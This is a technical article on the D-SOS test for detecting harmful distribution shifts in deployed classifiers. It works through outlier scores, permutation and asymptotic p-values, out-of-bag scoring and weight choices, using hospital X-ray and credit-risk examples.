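None of these scores reflects that some mistakes are worse than others, but the hospitals can write one that does. Suppose a missed pneumonia is ten times as bad as a needless alert, and the system alerts a doctor whenever the probability of pneumonia, p, is at least 0.2. The score is then the expected harm of the system's decision, which is 1 − p if it alerts and 10p if it doesn't. The table compares this score with two simpler ones: the predicted risk, p, and the lack of confidence, one minus the larger of p and 1 − p.

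| Predicted risk of pneumonia | Alert? | Lack of confidence | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | No | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Each score ranks a different X-ray highest. Predicted risk is highest for the patient most likely to be ill, and lack of confidence is highest for the prediction closest to even odds. Expected cost is highest for an X-ray that falls just short of triggering an alert, which is where a hospital worried about missing pneumonia would want D-SOS to put the most weight.

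The hospitals can compute the expected cost without diagnoses, but its accuracy depends on the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.02 to a group of patients and one in five of them has pneumonia, their true expected cost is 2 instead of 0.2. Once diagnoses arrive, the hospitals can score each decision by its actual cost, which is 10 for a missed case, 1 for a needless alert and 0 otherwise. That score has only three values, so they would need a permutation test to handle the ties.

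A score doesn't have to come from a model. *Noninferiority Test (D-SOS)*, a documentation page for Kamulete's Python package samesame, applies the test to a clinical trial of two treatments for leg discomfort. Patients had rated their relief, so the example subtracts each rating from the highest one to get a discomfort score. Average relief was 10.1 among the 28 patients on the standard treatment and 9.4 among the 42 on the new one. D-SOS gave a p-value of 0.12, so it did not find the new treatment worse at the usual significance level. The documentation advises users to pick scores whose higher values mean worse outcomes, such as high error or high risk.

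### One set of customers, two opposite results

The same model and data can produce an alarm or no sign of trouble, depending on the outlier score. samesame's *How to* guide to monitoring a credit risk model uses real credit records and a random forest that predicts default. The reference sample is the 7,683 customers whose external credit rating was above 63, and the new sample is the 2,188 customers with lower ratings.

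A forest trained to tell the two groups apart did so perfectly (AUC 1.0000), which was inevitable because its inputs included the rating that defined the groups. The guide then uses the predicted probability of default as the outlier score. The D-SOS statistic was 0.248, compared with 0.083 for samples that are alike, and the p-value was 0.0001. So a random new customer had a higher predicted risk than each of three random reference customers about 74% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the groups were alike.

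samesame's *How to* guide to monitoring model confidence keeps the customers and the model but changes the score. It uses LogitGap, the gap between the top class and the others after a conversion of the probabilities to log-odds. A small gap means low confidence, so small gaps count as bad. The average gap rose from 1.81 in the reference sample to 2.14 in the new one. The D-SOS statistic was 0.041 and the p-value 1.0000.

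There is no contradiction. With two classes, confidence is the distance of the probability from 0.5. A customer whose predicted probability of default is 0.75 is both riskier and more confidently classified than one at 0.35. (The guide recommends LogitGap over a simpler score, MaxLogit, which uses only the top class. With two classes, LogitGap is exactly twice MaxLogit, so both rank the customers identically and D-SOS gives the same result.)

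samesame recommends retraining or recalibrating the credit model after such an alarm. The evidence does not support that. Customers with poor credit ratings ought to receive higher predicted risks, and a perfectly accurate model would have set off the same alarm. The records include what actually happened to the new customers' loans, but the guide does not check the predictions against them. The alarm is still useful to a lender who worries about losses, because more defaults are probably on the way. For the hospitals, the equivalent score would raise an alarm every winter, when more patients have pneumonia, however well the classifier was working.

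A test result that raises no alarm is no more reliable as a guide to accuracy than one that does. According to samesame, a model can look "confidently wrong", and confidence is no substitute for a signal with direct business meaning.

### Typical flowers that are hard to classify

Kamulete's best illustration of why the score matters uses the iris data, a standard teaching dataset of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species, with four measurements per flower. The task is to name the species. Kamulete split the flowers in four different ways, always with two thirds as the reference sample and one third as the new sample, and tested each split with all four scores. The argument depends on two of these splits.

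In one iris example, the new sample contained only the flowers from the densest regions of the data. These are the most ordinary flowers by isolation score, and the test using that score raised no alarm. The tests using the error and uncertainty scores both gave evidence that the new sample was worse. Kamulete explains that some of the flowers in these dense regions lie where two species, *versicolor* and *virginica*, overlap. They are typical irises, but their species is hard to tell.

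The example shows that a density score can miss a harmful shift, although the split itself may have made the harm worse. Moving the densest flowers into the new sample removed them from Kamulete's training data, so the forests had to classify flowers from a region where they had few training examples. A deployed classifier trained on plenty of data from that region would probably do better, but the species would still overlap.

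X-rays can have the same problem. Early pneumonia may look much like a healthy lung with slightly poor contrast, and both may be common. If the hospitals start admitting patients earlier in their illness, the X-rays could look more ordinary on average while the diagnoses get harder.

### Alarms on random splits

Kamulete's other main example is a random split of the same flowers. The two-sample classifier score gave an s-value (minus the base-2 logarithm of the p-value) of around 8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. The other three scores gave little evidence that the new sample was worse. Kamulete concludes that an equality test alone would have caused a false alarm about a shift that is "essentially benign".

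But the flowers were split at random, so the null hypothesis of equal distributions was true and there was no shift to detect. If the p-value is valid, this was one of the false alarms that any test raises at its stated rate. A p-value this small occurs in one random split in 256. With four tests on the same split, the chance that at least one gives such a value is at most 1 in 64.

The two groups of flowers did differ, as any two groups do, but the p-value already allows for that because it compares the observed difference with the differences that chance produces. At a level of 0.05, D-SOS will raise an alarm on about 5% of random splits, whichever score it uses. The other three scores raised no alarm on this split, but the same would be true on most random splits, so this is weak evidence that they are insensitive to harmless changes. A better demonstration would repeat the split many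 times, or use a real but harmless change, like the brightness update.

The introductory example for samesame has the same flaw. It draws 600 reference scores and 600 new scores from the same normal distribution, so any difference between the samples is due to chance. The equality test gave a p-value of 0.0358 and D-SOS gave 0.9500, which the documentation presents as a real but harmless difference. The D-SOS p-value was high because the new sample happened to have fewer high scores, and a chance excess of high scores could have made it low instead.

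Kamulete's largest study of scores also relies on random splits. It covers 62 classification tasks from OpenML-CC18, a public collection of datasets for comparing classifiers. According to the supplement to the D-SOS paper, Kamulete divided each dataset into ten parts with similar class proportions, then used each part in turn as the new sample and the other nine as the reference sample. Doing this twice gave 20 splits per dataset. Testing every split with each of three scores (two-sample classifier, error and uncertainty) gave 3,720 tests.

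Kamulete then estimated an average s-value for each dataset and score, using a model that accounts for dependence between splits of the same data. The error and uncertainty scores gave the most similar results across datasets, and the classifier score agreed less well with either. This fits how the scores work, since the error and uncertainty scores both come from forests that predict the dataset's own labels and both tend to be high near the border between classes, while the classifier score comes from a forest trained for a different task.

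The supplement interprets a high average as a sign that a dataset is susceptible to "adverse shifts caused by sampling variation". Again, no distribution has shifted, so if the tests are valid, every dataset should have the same expected average. When the null hypothesis is true, an s-value exceeds k with probability 2^(−k). Kamulete averages the logarithms of the s-values and converts the result back, which gives about 0.81 for this distribution. With 20 independent splits, chance would spread the datasets' averages from roughly 0.46 to 1.42. The splits are not independent, so the real range will differ somewhat, but chance can easily make datasets look more or less "susceptible" when they are not.

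If the average were well above that range, the first explanation to consider would be a problem with the test. For example, a reference case's score comes from 167 trees and a new case's error score from all 500, so the two may not be perfectly comparable.

Random splits are good for checking the false-alarm rate, since about 62 of the 1,240 tests for each score should raise an alarm at a level of 0.05. They can also show whether two scores are affected by the same quirks of a dataset. Random splits contain neither harmful nor benign shifts, so they can't be used to measure how often a score raises an alarm for either kind.

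### When a score ranks errors badly

Most operators choose an isolation or uncertainty score because they have no labels and hope the score will serve as a proxy for errors. Labelled cases are needed to measure how well it does. Let A be the probability that a random misclassified case scores higher than a random correctly classified one. A is 1 if the score ranks every error above every correct prediction, and 0.5 if the score is unrelated to errors.

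Suppose a shift raises the classifier's error rate from e_ref to e_new, but misclassified cases and correctly classified cases each keep their old distribution of scores. If a new case and a reference case are both errors, or both correct, each is equally likely to score higher. Only the mixed pairs move the AUC away from 0.5, and adding them up gives

AUC − 0.5 = (e_new − e_ref) × (A − 0.5)

The next table applies this to an error rate that rises from 10% to 20%, with 1,000 cases in each sample and a one-sided test of the ordinary AUC at the 5% level.

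| A | AUC | Approximate chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 1% |

A score that ranks errors only slightly better than chance will miss most such shifts, and one that ranks them worse than chance will raise fewer alarms as the classifier gets worse. The weighted AUC follows a more complicated formula because it depends mainly on the highest scores, but a score unrelated to errors is just as useless with it.

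The hospitals can estimate A on their labelled reference X-rays before they rely on a score. The estimate may not hold later, because new kinds of data can produce errors that the score rates as normal. Density scores have this weakness. If an operator describes each X-ray by 1,000 independent measurements, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference sample, the density is highest for an image whose measurements are all exactly 0. Yet that image is unlike any reference X-ray, because the squares of a real X-ray's measurements add up to about 1,000, give or take 45, and this image's add up to 0.

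A faulty machine that sent the same blurred, average image every time would produce such cases. A density score would rate them as more typical than any real X-ray. An isolation forest would also rate them as typical, because a case in the middle of the range on every measurement takes many cuts to isolate. To catch the fault, the operator could score each image by how far its total is from 1,000, above or below.

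Uncertainty scores can fail on inputs far from the reference data. Suppose each tree in a forest predicts pneumonia when lung opacity exceeds a threshold between 40 and 60. A new machine records opacity on a different scale, so healthy lungs read 300. Every tree gives these patients the same high probability of pneumonia, so the standard error is almost zero. The isolation score would flag these images, since no reference X-ray has a reading near 300.

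Better scores may reduce these mistakes, but even Nguyen and colleagues' monitor raised alarms on some benign shifts. No score can detect a pure concept shift without new labels.

### Combining scores

Since the isolation score caught the misread opacities and the uncertainty score caught the difficult irises, an operator may want to use both. The simplest way is to run a separate D-SOS test for each score, but that increases false alarms. Four independent tests at a level of 0.05 have a 19% chance of raising at least one alarm when nothing has changed. Running each test at 0.0125 keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, but reduces the tests' power.

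*Ensembling Shift Detectors* similarly combines whole detectors. It reports that detectors based on the inputs are more sensitive to changes in those inputs, while a detector based on the classifier's outputs was designed specifically for changes in class proportions. The paper argues for using several detectors because an operator rarely knows in advance which type of shift will occur. However, its null hypothesis is still that the distributions are equal, so the combination catches more shifts but doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

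The other approach is to merge several scores into one number per case and run D-SOS once. The scores have different scales, so the operator should first convert each to a reference percentile. The merging rule can change which case ranks as worse. Suppose one X-ray is at the 95th percentile on both the isolation and the uncertainty score, and another is at the 99.9th percentile for isolation but only the 30th for uncertainty. Averaging ranks the first X-ray as worse (0.95 against 0.65), while taking the higher percentile ranks the second as worse (0.999 against 0.95).

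*Combine and Conquer* (2024) treats the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a problem of meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that pools results from separate studies. Fisher's method, a standard tool in that field, multiplies p-values together and takes −2 times the natural logarithm of the product. Here, each p-value is one minus a score's percentile. The method gives 12.0 for the X-ray that is fairly unusual on both scores and 14.5 for the one that is extreme on a single score. One very bad score can therefore outweigh a good one, though less completely than when taking the higher percentile. Converting Fisher's number into an overall p-value normally requires independent scores, which these are not, but D-SOS doesn't need that p-value because it uses the number only to rank cases.

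Merging scores also adds noise to the ranking when one of them is uninformative. An alarm from a merged score doesn't show whether the new cases are strange, uncertain or both, so the operator should keep the separate scores for the investigation.

A third option is to run an equality test alongside D-SOS and read the two results together. The samesame guide has a table of actions, which advises, for example, monitoring closely if only the equality test raises an alarm and suspecting concept drift if only D-SOS does. The advice about concept drift makes sense for an error score but is wrong for the predicted default risk in the guide's own example. A fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs, so predicted risk can truly rise only if the inputs change. If only D-SOS raises an alarm in that case, either the equality test lacked the power to detect the change or the alarm is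 due to chance.

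## From statistic to p-value: permutation, sample splitting and out-of-bag scores

An operator who finds T = 0.090 needs to know how often two samples from the same distribution would give a value at least that high. That frequency depends on the sample sizes and on how the score function was obtained.

### Shuffling fixed scores

The easy case is when the operator fixed the score function in advance, using separate data. This is true for the hospitals if they score X-rays by the deployed classifier's lack of confidence, because the classifier was trained on neither sample.

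If nothing has changed, any other way of assigning the "reference" and "new" labels to the same X-rays was equally likely, a property statisticians call exchangeability. So the operator can shuffle the labels, recompute T each time, and see how unusual the actual value is.

Suppose three reference X-rays have scores of 10, 20 and 40, and two new ones have scores of 30 and 50. By the percentile formula, T is 0.216. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five scores to call new, and only one other choice, 40 and 50, gives a higher T (0.333). Two of the ten labellings, including the actual one, therefore have a T of at least 0.216, so the p-value is 0.2. The smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so with three reference cases and two new ones the test can never raise an alarm at the 0.05 level.

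This permutation test is exact. Its false-alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level, however small the samples are and however many scores tie.

With 1,000 cases on each side, there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ labellings, so a computer tries a random selection of them. Kamulete takes the p-value to be the share of shuffles in which T is at least as high as the observed value. If no shuffle gets that high, this formula returns exactly zero, which would mean that the observed T was impossible under the null hypothesis. The usual correction counts the actual labelling as one more shuffle:

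p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Here m is the number of shuffles and b is the number in which T is at least as high as the observed value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) use the same correction in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* for conformal p-values, which compare a single new case with a reference sample. They note that the correction makes the test exactly valid and rules out a p-value of zero. With 1,000 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so testing at a level of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 shuffles.

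A p-value of zero is especially awkward for Kamulete, who reports results as s-values, because its s-value would be infinite. An s-value of k means that the result is as surprising as k heads in a row from a fair coin. A p-value of 0.05 is an s-value of 4.3, and a p-value of 0.001 is an s-value of 10. With the correction, 1,000 shuffles can never give an s-value above 10.

The s-value scale is useful for reports because it does not exaggerate small differences around the alarm level. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 fall on opposite sides of 0.05, but their s-values, 4.6 and 4.1, differ by about half a coin toss. Like a p-value, an s-value does not measure the size of the harm.

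### The normal approximation

For large samples, a formula can replace the shuffling. If the scores are independent and have no ties, T varies around 1/12 in roughly a normal curve, with variance

a (1/n_new + 1/n_ref)

where n_new and n_ref are the sample sizes. Kamulete gives a as 0.008928571, which is 1/112. It follows from the percentile form of the statistic, in which T is the average of u³/3 over the new cases. When the samples are alike, u spreads evenly between 0 and 1, so the mean of u³ is 1/4 and the mean of u⁶ is 1/7. The variance of u³/3 for one case is therefore

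(1/9) × (1/7 − 1/16) = (1/9) × (9/112) = 1/112

Averaging over the new cases divides this by n_new. That would be the whole variance if the operator knew the reference distribution exactly, but the reference sample also varies by chance. If it happens to contain too many high scores, the new cases get lower percentiles, and T falls by about as much as the same excess among the new cases would raise it. To a close approximation,

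T − 1/12 = ⅓ × (mean of u³ over new cases − mean of u³ over reference cases)

where u is now the percentile in the distribution that both samples share. The two means vary independently, so their variances add, which gives the second term. In the dsos code, *R/pvalue-asymptotic.R* computes the two parts as 1/14 − 1/16 and 1/63 − 1/144, and each of them equals 1/112.

With 1,000 cases on each side, the variance is 2/112,000 and the standard deviation is 0.0042. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when T is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 1/12:

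0.0833 + 1.645 × 0.0042 = 0.0903

On that line, a random new X-ray outscores three random reference X-rays 27% of the time instead of 25%.

| Reference cases | New cases | Standard deviation of T | 5% alarm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0134 | 0.1053 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0903 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0883 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0855 |

Multiplying the reference sample by a hundred helps less than multiplying both samples by ten, because the variation in the new sample remains.

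The approximation produces slightly too many false alarms on small samples. It assumes that T averages 1/12 when both samples come from the same distribution, but the software's average is slightly higher, as explained in the section on the statistic. This difference alone raises the false-alarm rate at the 5% level to about 5.6% with 1,000 cases in each sample and about 7% with 100.

The code also rounds very small p-values to zero. It computes the p-value as one minus the area below T, so the result is exactly zero when T is more than about 8.3 standard deviations above 1/12. Computing the upper tail directly in R fixes this.

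### Scores learned from the data under test

All of this assumes that neither sample influenced the score function. The two-sample classifier score from the previous section breaks that assumption, because its forest learns from the labels "reference" and "new".

A forest largely memorises the labels of the cases it is trained on. If it then scores those same cases, it ranks almost every new case above almost every reference case, even when the two samples come from the same distribution, so T approaches its maximum of 1/3. With 1,000 cases on each side, that is 59 standard deviations above 1/12. Shuffling the finished scores would not correct this, because the forest was already fitted to the original labels.

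Kamulete's three procedures deal with this in different ways.

**Permutation with refitting** repeats the learning in every shuffle:

1. Fit the score function to the two samples, score every case and compute T.
2. Pool the cases and shuffle the labels "reference" and "new", keeping the sample sizes the same. Each X-ray keeps its own diagnosis if the score uses one.
3. Fit the score function again from scratch, as if the shuffled labels were real, and recompute T.
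4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the observed T with the shuffled values.

Overfitting inflates the observed T and the shuffled values alike, so the comparison is fair. Like the test with fixed scores, this one is exact if the cases are exchangeable. But it can still miss a real shift, because if the forest memorises any labels it receives, T is near 1/3 in every shuffle. The operator should therefore still use a score function that generalises to unseen cases.

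The procedure is slow. If fitting a forest takes one minute, 1,000 shuffles take almost 17 hours. Kamulete caps the number of shuffles at 1,000 and usually needs fewer by using a sequential method that the statistician Axel Gandy published in 2009. After each shuffle, the method checks whether the results so far are enough to tell if the p-value is above or below the alarm level. If 10 of the first 20 shuffles reach the observed T, the p-value is almost certainly above 0.05, because at a p-value of 0.05 this would happen about once in a hundred million times. If none of the first 200 shuffles reaches it, the p-value is almost certainly below 0.05, because at 0.05 this would happen about 3.5 times in 100,000. Gandy's limits also account for the repeated checks.

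Early stopping is enough to decide whether to raise an alarm, but it gives only a rough p-value. Adding one to both counts gives an exact p-value when the number of shuffles is fixed in advance. An operator who wants to report the p-value or its s-value should therefore run a fixed number of shuffles.

**Sample splitting** uses some cases to learn the score and the others to compute T:

1. Divide each sample at random, for instance in half.
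2. Fit the score function to the first half of each sample.
3. Score only the second halves and compute T from them.
4. Get the p-value from the normal approximation, using the sizes of the second halves.

The score function does not depend on the second halves, so the easy case applies again. If the samples are small or some scores are tied, an operator can shuffle the second-half scores instead of using the approximation. Shuffling takes seconds because the forest doesn't need to be refitted.

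Splitting leaves 500 cases on each side, which raises the standard deviation of T from 0.0042 to 0.0060 and the alarm line from 0.0903 to 0.0932. It also halves the number of cases available to train the forest. The p-value depends on the split, so an operator must not try several and keep the one they like. If the score is trained only on reference data, as an isolation forest can be, the new sample does not need to be split, and the alarm line is 0.0918.

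**Out-of-bag scoring** avoids sacrificing any cases:

1. Fit one forest to all the cases.
2. Score each case using only the trees that did not learn from it.
3. Compute T from all the scores.
4. Get the p-value from the normal approximation.

Cross-validation can replace out-of-bag scoring when the score function is not a forest. The operator divides the cases into, say, ten parts and scores each part with a function fitted to the other nine.

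| Procedure | Fits of the score function | Cases that count towards T | What the p-value relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation with refitting | Up to 1,001 | All | Exchangeable cases |
| Sample splitting | 1 | Half, if the operator splits both samples evenly | Independent cases, large samples, few ties |
| Out-of-bag or cross-validated scores | 1, or one per part | All | The same, and scores that hardly depend on one another |

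### Can an operator trust the out-of-bag version?

Out-of-bag scores depend on one another because each case helps to train the trees that score the others. The normal approximation ignores this.

An extreme example shows how badly that can go wrong. There are 1,000 reference cases and 1,000 new cases, nothing has changed, and the operator scores each case with a function fitted to the other 1,999. The function finds no pattern, so it gives each left-out case the share of new cases among those 1,999. That share is 999/1,999 for a new case and 1,000/1,999 for a reference case. Every reference case therefore scores slightly higher than every new case, T is 0, and the test can't raise an alarm. Random forests are much noisier than this, so the effect is weaker, but the example shows that leaving a case out does not make its score independent of its label. Permutation with refitting would handle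 the example correctly, because every shuffle would also give a T of 0.

There is little published evidence on how often the out-of-bag version raises false alarms. Kamulete compared the procedures in 144 simulated settings, nine of which contain no shift. These nine combine samples of 400, 800 or 1,600 cases with 4, 8 or 16 measurements per case. Kamulete compares the out-of-bag and permutation versions only over all 144 settings and reports no separate false-alarm rate for the nine, where agreement between the versions would be reassuring. The package's simulations, in *tests/testthat/test-asymptotic-null.R*, compare the null formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples at several sizes, but they draw every score independently.

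In work on conformal p-values, a related method, Hennhöfer and colleagues write that methods using cross-validated or out-of-bag scores make better use of scarce data but lack the exact guarantee that comes with a separate calibration sample.

An operator can measure the false-alarm rate by splitting the reference sample in two at random, treating one part as new, and running the whole procedure, including the fitting. Over 500 such splits, a test at the 5% level should raise about 25 alarms. The estimated rate has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so 60 alarms would be clear evidence that the true rate is above 5%.

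The hospitals can usually best avoid the problem by using confidence, predicted risk or expected cost as the score. These all come from a classifier that already exists, so the hospitals can shuffle fixed scores and get an exact test.

### Reference scores from the training data

The most damaging mistake is to take the reference scores from cases used to train the classifier. Kamulete warns in the dsos manual that this "voids the test validity", because the reference scores are then overly optimistic while the new ones are not.

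A classifier might misclassify 2% of its training X-rays and 10% of all others. Suppose the hospitals compare its errors on 1,000 training X-rays and 1,000 new ones. If every error scores higher than every correct prediction, and the two samples have otherwise similar scores among errors and among correct predictions, T will be about 0.103. The test will raise an alarm more than 99% of the time, even though the classifier does exactly as well on the new X-rays as it did on held-out data.

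The manual's remedy is to take the reference scores from a fresh validation set. The same remedy applies to any score function that learns from data, such as an isolation forest.

### Outliers in the reference sample

A reference sample may contain bad cases that nobody noticed, such as X-rays from a faulty machine. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved that, for conformal p-values, this contamination makes false alarms rarer than the stated level when the hidden outliers tend to score higher than normal cases. They confirmed this on nine datasets. Contamination also reduces power, because a new outlier stands out less.

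D-SOS also loses power when the reference sample contains outliers. Suppose 5% of new X-rays come from a faulty machine and get higher outlier scores than all normal ones. With 1,000 X-rays in each sample and no faulty ones in the reference sample, the chance of an alarm is about 90%. If 2% of the reference X-rays come from an equally faulty machine, that chance falls to about 54%. If 5% do, both samples come from the same distribution and any alarm is due to random variation.

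Bashari and colleagues show that deleting the highest reference scores can push the false alarm rate above the stated level, because it removes normal cases that happen to score high. If the hospitals delete the top 5% of a clean reference sample, about 5% of ordinary new X-rays will score higher than everything left, and D-SOS will raise a false alarm nearly nine times in ten.

Bashari and colleagues suggest asking experts to label a limited number of the highest-scoring reference cases, for example 50, and deleting only the confirmed outliers. Their guarantees are for conformal p-values and don't automatically apply to D-SOS. The hospitals also need to decide what counts as an outlier. Blurred X-rays belong in the reference sample if they are a normal part of the work and the developers accepted the classifier's performance on them.

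### Repeated patients and time series

Ten X-rays of one patient contain less information than X-rays of ten patients. Both shuffling and the normal approximation treat the two sets as equally informative, so they underestimate how much T varies by chance.

If each sample has 100 patients with ten X-rays each, and the values of u³ for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of T is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as the formula gives. A test at the 5% level then raises a false alarm about 24% of the time. The hospitals can fix this by using one X-ray per patient or by shuffling patients rather than individual X-rays.

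Time series have a similar problem. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that when neighbouring observations resemble each other, their order in time or location in space carries information, which breaks exchangeability. If one technician's settings affect every X-ray on a shift, for example, the hospitals could shuffle whole shifts rather than individual X-rays, provided there are enough shifts and they are roughly independent.

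### When improvements and outliers cancel

The false-alarm guarantee applies when the two samples' scores have the same distribution. The null hypothesis of D-SOS, that the new sample is no worse, also includes cases where the scores are distributed differently but the differences balance out. In the earlier example, a quarter of the new X-rays scored above every reference X-ray and the rest scored below all of them, so T was 1/12 on average.

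T varies more in that situation than the formula allows for, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm about 6% of the time when the sample sizes are equal and about 14% of the time when the reference sample is far larger than the new one.

### What the dsos package offers

The latest version of Kamulete's R package on CRAN, R's public software archive, was still 0.1.2 in August 2026, which Kamulete published on 19 February 2023. It has five functions that return a p-value:

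| Function | What the user supplies | How it finds the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| pt_from_os | Finished scores | Shuffles the scores |
| at_from_os | Finished scores | Normal approximation |
| pt_refit | A score function | Shuffles the cases and refits each time |
| pt_oob | A function that returns out-of-bag scores | Shuffles the scores without refitting |
| at_oob | A function that returns out-of-bag scores | Normal approximation |

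The prefixes "pt" and "at" stand for "permutation test" and "asymptotic test", which uses the normal approximation. Kamulete recommends shuffling for small samples and the approximation for large ones. Shuffling in pt_oob doesn't remove the dependence between out-of-bag scores, because the forest is never trained on the shuffled labels. There is no function for sample splitting, so the operator splits the data, scores the held-out parts and passes the scores to one of the first two functions.

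The three permutation functions allow up to 2,000 shuffles by default, twice the maximum in the D-SOS paper, and use Gandy's early stopping. Their p-value is simply the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the observed T, so it too can be zero. The package also has a Bayesian version of the test, which gives the probability of an adverse shift instead of a p-value.

### A short procedure

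An operator with a deployed classifier could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a reference sample that neither the classifier nor the score function learned from. Have an expert check its highest-scoring cases, and delete only those that clearly do not belong.
2. Fix the score, the alarm level and the number of shuffles before looking at the new data.
3. Keep one case per patient or user, or plan to shuffle whole patients or users.
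4. Score both samples with the same fixed function and run pt_from_os. With thousands of cases and few ties, at_from_os gives nearly the same answer faster.
5. If the score has to learn from the new data, use pt_refit. If that takes too long, split the samples.
6. Run the whole procedure on a few hundred random splits of the reference sample, and check that the share of alarms is close to the chosen level.
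7. Report T, both sample sizes, the p-value and the s-value. If the software returned a p-value of zero after shuffling, rerun the test with a fixed number of shuffles and apply the correction.

These steps control the false-alarm rate of a single test, so a hospital that runs one every week also needs to correct for repeated testing.

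## How the choice of weights changes the power of the test

A hospital's test can have the correct false-alarm rate and still miss most of the shifts the hospital worries about. How often D-SOS detects a real shift depends on the score, the sample sizes and the weights. Kamulete weighted the threshold at reference percentile u by u². Other weights would give equally valid tests that are good at detecting different shifts.

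### A family of weights

Suppose the weight is u^k, where k is zero or more. Setting k = 0 weights every threshold equally and gives the plain AUC, while k = 2 gives D-SOS. A higher k puts more weight on the worst scores. The top tenth of thresholds carries 10% of the total weight when k = 0, 27% when k = 2 and 41% when k = 4.

The percentile form of D-SOS carries over to the whole family, with k + 1 in place of the 3:

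T_k = mean of u^(k+1) over the new cases / (k+1)

Each member of the family therefore converts each new case's rank into a number and averages these numbers. Statisticians call this average a linear rank statistic and have studied its power since the 1950s. In *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem*, Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2023) list raising the rank to a power among the standard ways to emphasize the highest scores. They rank each case within the pooled samples, whereas D-SOS ranks it among the reference cases only. For small shifts in large samples, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, so the classical results on power also apply to D-SOS.

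Suppose a small share θ of the new cases come from a faulty source and the rest are like the reference cases. The expected z statistic, which is the excess of T_k measured in standard deviations, is roughly

z = θ √[e × n_new × n_ref / (n_new + n_ref)]

The weights enter only through e, the efficiency, which is the squared signal divided by the variance:

e = (mean of u^(k+1) over the faulty cases − 1/(k+2))² / {(k+1)² / [(2k+3)(k+2)²]}

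For ordinary cases, u^(k+1) has mean 1/(k+2), and its variance is the expression in curly brackets. A test with twice the efficiency of another needs half as many cases for the same power.

The formula is simplest when every faulty case scores above the whole reference sample. Then u is 1 for all of them, the signal is (k+1)/(k+2), and the efficiency is 2k + 3. The next table adds two milder faults, with figures calculated from the formula rather than taken from published results.

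| Where the faulty cases score | AUC (k = 0) | D-SOS (k = 2) | k = 4 | Best possible rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every reference case | 3 | 7 | 11 | No limit |
| Evenly over the top tenth | 2.43 | 4.63 | 5.98 | 9 |
| Evenly over the top half | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 |

If a broken machine produces images worse than any in the reference sample, a test of the plain AUC needs 7/3 as many X-rays as D-SOS. If the faulty images are somewhere in the worse half, D-SOS needs about 26% more X-rays than the AUC test.

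The last column assumes that the operator knows in advance where the faulty cases will score. If faults are spread evenly over the top tenth, the best test compares how many new and reference cases score above the 90th percentile. So a single threshold is the best choice for an operator who knows where to set it, even though it earlier looked like a poor way to compare two samples.

With 1,000 cases in each sample and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the efficiencies translate into these approximate chances of an alarm:

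| Faulty cases in the new sample | AUC | D-SOS | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, above every reference case | 61% | 90% | 97% |
| 5%, evenly over the top tenth | 54% | 77% | 84% |
| 10%, evenly over the top half | 61% | 53% | 42% |

### The shift that suits each weight

For each k, the weight u^k is optimal against one pattern of faulty cases. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, trace this result to Erich Lehmann, who in 1953 looked for the locally most powerful rank test. Among tests that use only ranks and have the same false-alarm rate, this test has the most power when the share of faulty cases is close to zero. Lehmann showed that the Wilcoxon test, which is equivalent to a test of the AUC, is locally most powerful when each faulty case scores like the worse of two ordinary cases drawn at random. In 1985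 Taka-aki Shiraishi extended the result to any pattern of faulty scores.

The best number to assign to each rank is the density of the faulty cases at that rank. The worst of k + 2 draws from the reference distribution has a percentile density proportional to u^(k+1), and T_k averages u^(k+1). D-SOS is therefore the best rank test when a small share of new cases score like the worst of four reference cases.

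Suppose that for a few patients a technician takes four X-rays and the system files the worst one by mistake. Half of these images would lie above the 84th reference percentile, and about a third would be in the top tenth. Most would look like bad but ordinary images, so D-SOS is designed for a milder shift than a sudden influx of unprecedented outliers.

A slightly wrong k costs little. When the faulty cases score like the worst of k + 2 draws but the operator uses the weight u^j, the efficiency relative to the best test is

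(2j + 3)(2k + 3) / (j + k + 3)²

For the shift that suits D-SOS best, the plain AUC has 84% of the efficiency of D-SOS. For the shift that suits k = 4 best, D-SOS has 95% of the efficiency of the k = 4 test. The test with weight u, halfway between the AUC and D-SOS, is about 6% less efficient than the AUC for the shift that suits the AUC best, and about 3% less efficient than D-SOS for the shift that suits D-SOS best. Magnani and colleagues include this intermediate test among the candidates in their experiments.

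A shift can consist of a few faulty cases or a small movement in every case. Hur and Liang (2023) contrast these patterns in *Detecting Weak Distribution Shifts via Displacement Interpolation*. Their example is consumer spending in 1,655 US counties as it recovered from its plunge in the spring of 2020. The histogram kept a single hump, which moved upwards. It would have had two humps for a while if a growing number of counties had jumped from the old level to the new one.

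An ageing X-ray tube might gradually degrade all of a hospital's images in the same way. If the scores follow a logistic curve and all rise by the same small amount, the AUC gives the best rank test. The logistic curve is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. D-SOS has 84% of the AUC's efficiency in this case, or 86% if the curve is normal. The test with k = 4 has 67% for the logistic curve. These figures are again calculated from the classical formulas.

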